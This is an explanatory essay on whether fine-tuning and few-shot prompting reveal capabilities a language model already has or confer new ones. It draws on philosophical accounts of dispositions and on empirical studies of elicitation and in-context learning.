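# Revealing versus conferring capabilities through fine-tuning and other elicitation

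## What it means to reveal or confer a capability

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model, usually on far less data than its developers first used. It often raises the model's test scores, sometimes steeply. Fine-tuning reveals a capability if the model already had it and the extra training only made it show, and confers a capability if the model lacked it until the training. Papers use different terms for this distinction. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses "eliciting" and "teaching", while *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses "elicitation" and "creation". Evaluators, the people who test what models can do, also use "elicitation" more loosely for any attempt to get a model's best performance, whether or not the ability was there beforehand.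 This looser sense includes prompting and reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, and with each method there is the same question of whether it reveals a capability or confers one.

### Weights, training and prompts

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the model computes from its input. The model takes in text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An evaluator testing the model can therefore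 read the probabilities directly, without waiting to see what the model writes.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which may have learned a good deal of chemistry or French but simply continues text. Given an exam question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer, since exam questions tend to come in lists.

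Prompting means choosing a model's input to get a better output, for example by giving clearer instructions or putting several solved examples before the real question (few-shot prompting). It does not change the model's weights.

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Developers collect inputs paired with the answers they want, and train the model to make those answers more probable. They can adjust every weight, or they can freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter can store little information, which makes it useful for studying how much a round of fine-tuning added.

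In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated attempts more likely. The rating may reflect people's preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right.

The training method alone doesn't show whether a capability was revealed or conferred. Supervised fine-tuning supplies answers from outside, but the base model might often have given those answers anyway. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, but when it includes search or tool use, it may reach behavior that the base model practically never produces. Li and Liu therefore reject both the view that fine-tuning confers abilities while reinforcement learning can only reveal them, and the reverse view that fine-tuning merely imitates while reinforcement learning discovers.

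### Capability and performance

A capability is what a system would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whereas performance is what it does on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated a speaker's competence in a language from what the speaker actually says, including mistakes. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply it to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He still has this ability when a dim room or a distraction causes him to make mistakes.

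It is also possible to perform well without having the capability. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen these vases before and memorized their labels, in which case his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. He might also be lucky. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any given correct answer, but nobody would say it has the ability to answer.

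Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model counts as trying to add, for instance, if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it does not count as trying to add, because it will still output 57 when 23 is changed to 24. The conditions that may vary include the prompt and the software around the model, but not fine-tuning, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and network architecture, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Whether fine-tuning should be excluded depends on whether a capability belongs to the weights as they stand.

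A failed test is weak evidence that a capability is absent, because the result depends on the prompt, the software around the model and the grading method as well as on the model itself. Children, for example, may fail a false-belief test (a test of whether they understand that someone else can believe something untrue) because the wording of the question confused them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a close parallel, in which a base model cannot reply in the format that a false-belief test requires but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. More mundane causes are also common. METR (2024), a research group that evaluates advanced models, lists a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model's mistaken statement that it cannot use the internet. METR calls such failures "spurious"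 and expects a small amount of training or a software fix to remove them.

Millière and Rathkopf observe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) that people studying language models readily use the distinction to discount a success but almost never to excuse a failure. That seems a fair complaint, though the claim that a model has a capability it failed to show needs its own evidence. Proving that a model lacks a capability is harder still, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to do so without testing the model on every possible input.

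### From 20% to 80%

Suppose evaluators give a model several hundred multiple-choice questions about wild mushrooms. Each question describes a mushroom and lists five possible families, labeled A to E. The model scores 20%, the same as blind guessing. The evaluators then fine-tune it on 100 solved questions, none of them from the test, and its score rises to 80%. There are at least three possible explanations for the improvement.

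Perhaps the model learned the answer format. The original model could already identify the mushrooms, but it wrote its answers as short essays, and the grading program took the first capital letter from A to E as the answer. An essay beginning "A mushroom with white gills" was graded as answer A. Letters chosen this way are unrelated to the mushrooms, so about a fifth of them matched. Every answer in the 100 examples was a single letter, and the model learned to answer that way. This may take very little training. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model could sensibly respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and that a single example may be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted.

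Perhaps the model could already identify mushrooms. In that case, the developer, worried that somebody would eat the wrong one, had trained it not to help with identification, so it chose answer letters without regard to the description until fine-tuning undid that training. Harding and Sharadin think ordinary refusal training works roughly this way, making a model try less often but mostly not changing how well it does when it tries. They note that light fine-tuning easily reverses such training and that clever prompts get around it. They also concede that if no prompt could get past the refusals, many people would want to say that the ability was gone, although the simple "if it tried" definition might still count it as present.

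Or perhaps the model learned the task. In that case, the original model could not match features to families, so its answers were guesses. A hundred examples, about twenty per family, were enough for it to learn that rusty-brown spores indicate one family and brittle flesh another.

If the cause was the format or the withholding, fine-tuning revealed the capability. If the model learned the task, fine-tuning conferred it. A little algebra shows why the scores can't decide between them. Let *c* be the share of questions for which the model can work out the family, and let *e* be the share of those for which its knowledge reaches the grader. On all other questions the grader receives what amounts to a guess, which is right one time in five. Then

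score = *ce* + 0.2(1 − *ce*).

A score of 20% means *ce* is 0, and a score of 80% means *ce* is 0.75. The test measures only the product, so *c* may have been 0.75 all along while *e* rose from 0 to 1, or *e* may have been 1 all along while *c* rose from 0 to 0.75. Both may also have risen, which is probably the usual case outside of invented examples.

More evidence can narrow the possible explanations. Suppose the evaluators repair the grading program and the original model now scores 52%. Then *ce* was already 0.4 without any training, and 32 of the 60 points came from the grading. If the score stays at 20% after the repair, they have ruled out the essays as the explanation, but the model may still be withholding.

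Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning, strictly speaking, produces a different model, but that if very little computation is enough to bring out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. Using only 100 examples could provide evidence of this kind, but its strength depends on the task. A hundred sentence pairs could not teach the vocabulary of Finnish, so a jump from 20% to 80% on a broad test of Finnish translation would strongly suggest that the ability was already there. The telltale features of five mushroom families fit into a paragraph, so 100 examples could easily have taught the model all of them, and the small number is little evidence that it already had the ability.

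### Two errors, and why open weights raise the stakes

If the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, evaluators who fail to draw it out may call the model safe and expose the public to a real danger. Evaluators who train the ability into the model may wrongly conclude that the model already had it, in which case the 80% partly measures their own training data. That mistake may keep a useful system off the market, or send people looking for dangerous knowledge that the original model never contained.

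METR's guidelines try to steer between the two. Evaluators should fix spurious failures, even on the final test. They should try in good faith to fix "real" failures, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult technical concept, on a separate set of practice tasks, and leave any that remain at the final test unfixed. Models should never train on solutions to the test tasks. This procedure depends on classifying failures correctly, and METR offered its categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested experimentally. METR acknowledges in its companion *autonomy evals guide* that the procedure may underestimate a model if evaluators mistake easily fixable failures for real ones, and overestimate it if they mistake real failures for spurious ones.

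Regulators have worried more about failing to detect a capability than about conferring one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use methods that minimize under-elicitation, and gives fine-tuning as an example. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do, which somewhat limits how far a tester should go.

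The question matters most for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block some requests and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, the company can do none of this, and anyone with the skill and the hardware can run the 100-example experiment. Donoway and colleagues point out that bringing out a latent ability may take only a little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it, whereas teaching a model a new ability presents a higher and more predictable barrier. The most advanced open-weight models are also only several months behind the best closed ones, according to an estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

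Testing an open-weight model as released is therefore not enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, holds that evaluators should judge such a model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. That means fine-tuning it before release. If its score then jumps from 20% to 80%, the fine-tuning may have either revealed the capability or conferred it, as in the mushroom example. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and cannot take the weights back if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

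## Whether a capability lies in the weights: intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions

A capability is what philosophers call a disposition. The usual example is fragility. A wine glass safe on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes such a statement true, and some of the hardest cases are those where the test changes the thing being tested. Fine-tuning a model to find out what it can do may be such a case.

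### Martin's wire

The most natural account of dispositions is the simple conditional analysis, which Lewis (1997) states in *Finkish Dispositions*. Roughly, a thing is disposed at a given time to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus at that time. On this account, sugar is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if someone put it in water.

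Lewis credits C. B. Martin with refuting the simple analysis. Martin's counterexample, which circulated among philosophers for years before he published it in 1994, concerns an electrical wire. A live wire, let us say, is one disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. Martin imagines a dead wire attached to a machine, the "electro-fink", which detects any conductor touching the wire and immediately makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis counts the wire as live even while it is dead and nothing is touching it. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, in which case the simple analysis counts a live wire as dead.

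Lewis calls the dead wire's lack of a disposition to conduct "finkish", because the touch that would test for the disposition would also supply it. He points out that an ordinary device can do much the same as Martin's reversed machine. A sensitive, fast-acting circuit breaker cuts off the current before enough has flowed to electrocute anyone.

Evaluators who fine-tune a model before testing it may be like someone testing Martin's dead wire. In the mushroom example, the original model would score 80% if it went through the whole procedure. This would be true even if it could not yet tell one mushroom family from another, because the training gives it 100 lessons on the subject.

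### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps a conditional in the analysis but also requires that a property of the object help cause the response. When someone strikes a glass and it breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, together cause the breaking. Lewis calls such a property a causal basis, and holds that to be fragile is to have one. The dead wire has no causal basis for conducting until the machine acts, so it is not live, even though current would flow if the wire were touched.

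To qualify, a property B must meet three conditions. The glass must have B before the blow. It must also be true that the glass would break if it were struck and kept B long enough for the breaking to finish. A glass that would harden on impact can therefore still be fragile, because it would break if it kept its present structure. Finally, the blow and B must jointly cause the breaking, since otherwise the color of the glass might qualify just because it was present throughout.

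Lewis then adds a condition to deal with a glass that has B but lacks another property, B′, and needs both in order to break. If a blow would instantly give the glass B′, the glass would break, and B would be part of the cause. Yet the glass on the shelf is not fragile, because part of what it needs is missing. Lewis therefore requires B to be the complete cause as far as the glass's own properties are concerned. The finished analysis, slightly reworded, is this:

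*x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if, at *t*, *x* has an intrinsic property B such that, if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept B until some later time *t*′, then *s* and *x*'s having B would together cause *r*, with no other intrinsic property of *x* needed to complete the cause.

"Intrinsic" means, roughly, that having the property depends only on *x* itself and not on its surroundings.

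Lewis rejects a shorter version, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while all its intrinsic properties stayed the same. A glass whose intrinsic properties stayed the same could not bend or vibrate under the blow, so it would not break. Lewis therefore requires only that the glass keep the causal basis of its fragility during the test.

Lewis also describes a glass that has one basis for fragility, B1, and lacks another, B2. A blow would make it lose B1 and gain B2. The glass is fragile on the shelf because it has B1, and it would break if someone struck it, so even the simple analysis gives the right answer. But the breaking would not manifest the fragility it had on the shelf, because B2, not B1, would cause the glass to break.

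### Prompts and new weights

A prompt acts on a model much as a blow acts on an ordinary glass. The weights exist before the prompt, stay the same while the model runs, and together with the prompt produce the answer. The model's internal states change as it processes the text, but the inside of a glass also changes when it is struck. (Activation steering, which adds a vector to those states, is harder to classify, because a change to the weights could have the same effect.) If a better prompt makes the model succeed without supplying the answer, then by Lewis's analysis the model already had the capability.

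Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the stimulus is harder to separate from the model. The causal basis may still survive, since B is a property of the model and a tuned model may keep whatever part of the network matched spore colors to mushroom families. With adapters, the small sets of added numbers described earlier, all the original weights stay frozen during training. But this case looks like the glass with B and without B′. If the original weights needed the adapter to produce the right answers, they were only part of the cause, and on Lewis's analysis the original model lacked the disposition, however small the adapter is.

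Whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a disposition depends largely on which stimulus and response the disposition involves. The model in the mushroom example could identify mushrooms but wrote essays when the grading program expected a letter. It was not disposed to answer the bare question with the right letter, and fine-tuning gave it that disposition. But it was already disposed to name the right family when asked in a suitable way, and fine-tuning made that show in the score. The same 100 examples therefore conferred one disposition and revealed another, and the evaluators presumably cared about the ability to identify mushrooms. After a successful round of fine-tuning, it is therefore useful to find out whether any input could have drawn the same knowledge from the earlier weights.

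Even if the original model had the capability, the tuned model might succeed in a different way, as in Lewis's example of the glass with two bases. Suppose the original model could have identified the mushrooms by drawing on field guides in its pretraining data, given the right prompt. Fine-tuning might still have installed a shortcut, such as picking one family whenever the description mentions rusty-brown spores. The original model would then have had the capability, but the tuned model's 80% score would not be a manifestation of it.

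Models do sometimes use shortcuts of this sort. Harding and Sharadin describe a 2019 finding by McCoy and colleagues about BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Simple rules of thumb largely explained its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples built so that these rules gave wrong answers. Evaluators could test a tuned mushroom model the same way, using descriptions in which the telltale spore color points to the wrong family.

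### Being able and being ready to learn

Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that Martin's dead wire does have the disposition to conduct when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink might be unable to change some wires, but this one would respond by becoming live, and that responsiveness is a fact about the wire itself. Hájek still accepts that the wire is dead, and so rejects the assumption that "live" simply means "disposed to conduct when touched".

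This suggests that a base model may be disposed to pass a chemistry test after fine-tuning, in the sense that fine-tuning would change it so that it passed, and still be unable to do chemistry. Similarly, a bright student who has never studied Finnish could learn it but cannot speak it. Readiness to learn is a real property of a model, and it varies between models. One may need 100 examples where another needs a million. But with no limit on training, almost any network would be disposed to acquire almost any capability, so evaluators would learn very little if they treated this readiness as the capability itself.

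Calling fine-tuning a form of elicitation blurs the difference between what a model can do and what it could readily come to do, because "what we can elicit from this model" covers both. Whether the difference matters in practice depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone deciding which model to train further may care more about what each model could readily come to do.

### What two identical weight files could differ in

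Lewis requires the causal basis to be intrinsic because he holds that two things have the same dispositions if they are exactly alike in themselves and governed by the same laws of nature. He imagines a sorcerer who resolves to cast a hardening spell on an ordinary fragile glass the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is exactly like the other glasses from its production line, which are fragile. Lewis concludes that it is fragile too and that the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer. In another of his examples, Willie is a weak pacifist whose very big brother would make anyone who bothered Willie regret it. Lewis attributes the dangerous disposition to the brother.

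Jennifer McKitrick argued in a 2003 paper that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that perfect duplicates can differ in them. One of her examples, borrowed from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key's power to open a certain door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power, though the key itself has not changed. Weight is another example, since the same object would weigh less on the Moon. Vulnerability is a third, since a city that bombers could destroy stops being vulnerable once it has a perfect air defense system outside it, even if the city itself stays the same.

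Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that the key keeps its disposition, because its shape and solidity make it true that it would still open the door if someone put the old lock back. Likewise, Park says, the city remains vulnerable behind its defenses. Park also reads McKitrick as denying that extrinsic dispositions cause anything. In that case, they explain nothing about how the key and the door interact, and Ockham's razor is a reason not to posit them. Finally, Park argues that a glass alone in the universe would still be fragile, because it is no different in itself from a glass in a kitchen.

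The reply about the key implies that every key has the power to open this door, since any key would open it if someone fitted a matching lock. A true conditional about a different lock therefore can't be enough to give a key that power. Park observes that the city *would* be vulnerable if its defenses were destroyed, but this doesn't help the case, because it suggests that the city isn't vulnerable now. It seems better to say that "can open" covers two properties. Duplicate keys always share the power to turn locks of a certain shape, while the power to open a particular front door depends on which lock the door has.

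Masking poses some difficulty for Lewis's own principle that duplicates share their dispositions. Packing material around a fragile glass would prevent it from breaking without changing the glass, and philosophers call this masking the disposition. Lewis prefers to say that the wrapped glass is disposed to break if struck *without its packing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that this makes it easier to deny that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. But an unwrapped duplicate certainly has that disposition, so the denial would mean that duplicates can differ in their dispositions. Hájek rejects Lewis's principle outright, arguing that a match in a kitchen is disposed to light and its duplicate in a vacuum is not.

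Suppose two computers hold identical copies of a weight file and run it with the same network architecture. Given the same tokens, the two copies assign the same probabilities to the next token, apart from rounding errors. Their surroundings can still differ. One copy may have a search engine, or a filter that blocks its answers. The way the software splits text into tokens can also matter. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which a change of this kind significantly improved language models' results on an abstract reasoning test. The copies may also face different targets. One may be able to break into one hospital's network while the other cannot break into a second hospital's, because the second hospital has repaired the flaw. As with Shoemaker's key, the natural conclusion is that the copies share an ability to exploit flaws of that type but differ in which networks they can enter.

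Models with identical weights can also differ in whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred a capability. Suppose that two developers fine-tune different base models and, by coincidence, end up with exactly the same weights. Only one of the base models could already identify mushrooms. The tuned models have the same capabilities, but fine-tuning revealed the ability in one case and conferred it in the other. Whether a capability lies in the present weights may be an intrinsic matter, but whether fine-tuning put it there depends on how those weights relate to the earlier ones. Evaluators who have only the tuned model can establish what it does, and perhaps how it does it, but they need evidence about the earlier model to tell whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred the ability.

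### The model alone and the model in its surroundings

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, side with Lewis and describe capabilities as stable, intrinsic features of a system. For mathematical ability, they take the causal basis to be the model's weights and architecture, which combine with a problem to produce a right or wrong answer. They express a disposition as a probability,

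*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*),

where *v* is the behavior of interest, *π* stands for the relevant features of the situation, and *θ* for the relevant properties of the system. If *v* is a correct sum, *π* might be the number of digits. To measure the ability, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the number of digits, and records how the probability of a correct answer changes. The result is a curve rather than a single score.

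Using probabilities also avoids a difficulty that Hájek raises for Lewis. A glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck is surely fragile, but it is false that it *would* break, or that any of its properties would cause it to break, because it might survive. A glass with one small tough spot raises the same problem, since the blow might land there. Language models resemble both glasses, because their answers vary by chance and a model may fail a question it normally answers if the wording is unlucky. If having a capability required guaranteed success, models would have hardly any capabilities.

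In the formula, fine-tuning before testing changes *θ* to a new value *θ*′, so the evaluator measures a curve for *θ*′. This measurement is valid for the tuned model, but to treat it as a measurement of the original, the evaluator needs a reason to think that the original would produce a similar curve if prompted better.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, seem to take the opposite view from Voudouris and colleagues. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks and assign it to agents together with their contexts. In their simplest example, a battery, a wire and a bulb socket can light a bulb when properly connected. All three parts are needed, so the disposition belongs to them together. They also compare three people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto can eventually reach a museum in Manhattan because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Another person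 gets there faster with a notebook of directions. A third, who has lost his phone in the woods, can only wander. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the grid and the notebook are parts of the system that navigates.

They raise the obvious objection, which they call profound. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant, so why should the street grid be part of the navigator? They answer that something belongs to the surroundings if the agent needs it for every type of task, as Otto needs oxygen, and to the intelligent system if it matters only for some. They admit that this test won't settle every case. It may not settle even the case of the plant, which hardly needs carbon dioxide for everything it does. A change in performance with context doesn't show that the ability belongs partly to the context, just as a glass breaking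 under a hammer doesn't show that its fragility belongs partly to the hammer.

The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Barack and Jaegle decline to say how their internal/external distinction relates to the intrinsic/extrinsic one, and the power to light a bulb could well be intrinsic to the battery, wire and socket taken together. Voudouris and colleagues say no choice of what to measure is universally correct. An evaluator may study the base model, the model with its instructions and filters, or the whole product with its search tools, as long as the report says which. They compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The box leaves the glass as fragile as before, so the evaluator must not mistake the box's sturdiness for the glass's.

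Voudouris and colleagues hold that one can meaningfully compare two systems' capabilities even if nobody has tested them in identical conditions, but Barack and Jaegle deny that one can properly compare intelligence across agents in different contexts. Voudouris and colleagues' approach is easier to apply to a downloaded model, because the downloader receives the weights and the developer cannot know in advance which tools and filters will be used with them.

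### Evidence from a second model

The last section gave Harding and Sharadin's definition in terms of "trying". More exactly, they hold that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions whenever X is the aim that best explains its output. To apply this definition, an evaluator tries several prompts and other settings, discards outputs that were not attempts at the task, and looks for a setting in which the remaining attempts reliably succeed. On this account, a perfect filter on harmful outputs masks the model's ability to produce them without removing it, as packing masks the fragility of a glass.

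Harding and Sharadin do not count fine-tuning as one of these background conditions, because they see no difference in kind between tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. Yet they treat success after tuning that takes little computation as indirect evidence about the original model, and they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computation needed.

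There is no contradiction in this, because a fine-tuned model's success can be evidence about the original model. But the inference assumes that when a little training makes a model succeed, some prompt would probably have made the original model succeed too. Without that assumption, success after a little training is not evidence about whether the original model meets the definition.

The assumption is often plausible, but a little training can also add a small missing piece. A locksmith may need only ten seconds with a file to make a faulty key open a door. The short time shows that the key was nearly right, but the key did not open the door before the filing. Similarly, a model might contain almost everything it needs for a task but lack one connection that no prompt could replace. Such a model is like Lewis's glass with B and without B′. A small training run would make it succeed, and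 the small amount of training needed would show that the model had been close to having the ability, but not that it already had it.

The hardest case for Harding and Sharadin's two claims is one they raise themselves, a model trained so thoroughly to refuse that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. To allow for the intuition that this model has lost the ability, they offer an amended definition, on which a model can do X only if something practically available to it would typically result in its doing X if it tried. They suggest judging availability by the probability of the relevant outputs. For this model, that probability would be almost zero under any prompt.

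Now suppose that a short round of fine-tuning makes this model produce fluent hate speech. This is realistic, because further tuning easily undoes ordinary refusal training. According to their remark about small amounts of tuning, the result would be evidence that the original model had the ability. The amended definition implies that it did not, so the evidence would be misleading. The evidence could be right only under the simpler "if it tried" definition, even though only a change to the weights would have made the model try.

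## Few-shot prompting: finding a known task or learning a new one

Few-shot prompting might confer a capability as well as reveal one, even though it leaves a model's weights unchanged, because the solved examples in the prompt carry information. Harding and Sharadin treat these examples as a way of getting a model to "try". But the 100 solved mushroom questions might also teach a model the five families when they are included in the prompt, just as they might through fine-tuning.

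### GPT-3 and the scrambled words

Few-shot prompting became widely known through GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with an instruction alone, with one solved example, and with as many examples as its input could hold, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Examples about other facts could hardly have supplied the missing answers, so most of the gain probably came from revealing knowledge the model already had.

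Brown and colleagues also wanted tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data, so they distorted common words and asked GPT-3 for the originals. One task inserted a punctuation mark or space between every two letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 restored 8% of these words with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. When the letters were rotated, as in "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", its score rose from 4% to 38%. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards, even with 100 examples.

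Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 did seem to learn these tasks from the prompt, since it could rarely do them without examples. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they concede elsewhere, testing with no examples can be "unfairly hard" when an instruction leaves the expected format unclear. A single example raised the punctuation score by 37 points, and one example is better suited to clarifying the puzzle than to teaching a new skill. But clarifying a task isn't always enough, since GPT-3 still failed on the backwards words after a hundred examples, which surely made the task clear.

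Brown and colleagues left the general question open, suggesting that GPT-3 might do anything from recognizing a familiar task to learning a skill from scratch, depending on the task. They guessed that it learned from the prompt how to unscramble words, but held that it must have learned to translate during pretraining.

### Examples with the wrong answers

If a model learns a task from solved examples, wrong solutions should greatly reduce its accuracy. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using six language models, including GPT-3, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples. In one condition the labels were correct, and in the other they drew each label at random from the possible ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

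The random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Because a random label is sometimes right, Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. With these examples, the model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of correct examples on multiple-choice questions. It lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

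Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from texts in the usual way. Models shown texts without labels, or labels without texts, did about as badly as models shown no examples, or worse. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text and the kind of answer to expect, and relied on pretraining for the connection between the two.

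Min and colleagues conclude that whether their models learned new tasks from the prompt depends on what counts as learning. The models mostly did not pick up the link between inputs and labels, but they did adapt to a format and a set of possible answers. Some results that differ from the averages show that models do not always ignore the labels. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points on a set of financial news sentences, and Min and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues in which reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores.

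### Choosing among known tasks

A theory published a few months earlier helps to explain why wrong labels might matter so little. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that a model has learned many tasks, or "concepts", in pretraining, and that a prompt provides evidence about which one is wanted. With "task" in place of their "concept", their formula is

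*p*(output | prompt) = ∫ *p*(output | task, prompt) *p*(task | prompt) d(task).

In words, the model averages the answers it would give under each task, weighting each task by its probability given the prompt.

Suppose a model has learned only two ways of continuing "Marie Curie was", with her nationality or with her occupation, and initially finds them equally likely. When the task is nationality, it gives the correct nationality with probability 0.9. When the task is occupation, it does so with probability 0.1. With no examples, the probability of "Polish" is therefore

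0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Starting the prompt with "Albert Einstein was German" raises the probability of the nationality task from 0.5 to 0.9, because that sentence is nine times as likely under that task. The probability of "Polish" therefore rises to 0.82. Adding "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" raises the two probabilities to about 0.99 and 0.89.

More examples push the probability of "Polish" toward 0.9 but never past it, because that figure comes from what the model already knew about Curie. In the notation of the mushroom example, this kind of prompting raises *e*, the share of the model's knowledge that reaches the grader, and leaves *c*, the knowledge itself, unchanged. If the model gave a task zero probability at the start, that probability would stay at zero however many examples the prompt contained.

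Each example in this illustration divides the relative weight of the occupation task by nine, so after *n* examples it is (1/9)<sup>*n*</sup>. Xie and colleagues prove a more general result. Inferring the task is harder when a prompt strings together unconnected facts, because it looks unlike ordinary text. But if each example gives enough evidence about the task to outweigh this difference, the weight of the wrong tasks shrinks exponentially and the model's predictions become as good as possible. The texts and the set of labels are also evidence, so a prompt full of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" suggests that the task is sentiment classification even if half the labels are wrong.

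To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated by five sets of rules. The models' accuracy rose as the prompts gained more and longer examples, but prompting failed when the examples came from five new sets of rules. This result fits the idea that prompting can only select a known task, but a large model's pretraining data is far more varied than text from five sets of rules. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a model could handle some unfamiliar tasks by recombining familiar parts.

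### Labels without a meaning

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues looked for both processes in the same models. They call the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning". They compared prompts with correct labels, random labels and abstract labels across 16 classification datasets and three families of models. In the abstract condition, a number replaced each label and the prompt did not describe the task. Positive reviews might be 1 and negative ones 0, or the reverse. The researchers drew a new assignment for every test question, so the model could not have learned it in pretraining.

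With random labels, even the smallest models did better than guessing. The smallest GPT-3 model beat it by about 10 points after eight examples. Larger models and more examples barely improved on this. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but scores rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. The evidence from Min and colleagues came largely from smaller models, which may be why task recognition seemed to explain almost all of few-shot performance.

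The large models in this experiment learned from the prompt which number stood for which class, but presumably not how to tell a favorable review from a hostile one. On harder questions about whether one sentence follows from another, scores with abstract labels rose more slowly, which fits the idea that the prompt supplied labels for distinctions the models could already draw. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the new pattern back onto concepts from pretraining.

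Researchers have since mostly studied how task recognition and task learning interact inside a model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse few-shot performance. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling one group of heads caused task recognition to collapse, while disabling the other mainly made the models choose the wrong label. The distinction therefore seems to correspond to something in the network, but these results don't show how much of a "learned" task was already in the model.

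### Kalamang from a book

A whole language is much more to learn than a number code. Tanzer and colleagues built a test around Kalamang, a Papuan language that, according to *Cartridges* (2025), has virtually no presence on the web. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations in its input, and has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the early results for translation into Kalamang. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference version. Tanzer and colleagues' best system scored 45.8, and a linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the entire book as input, later scored 59.1.

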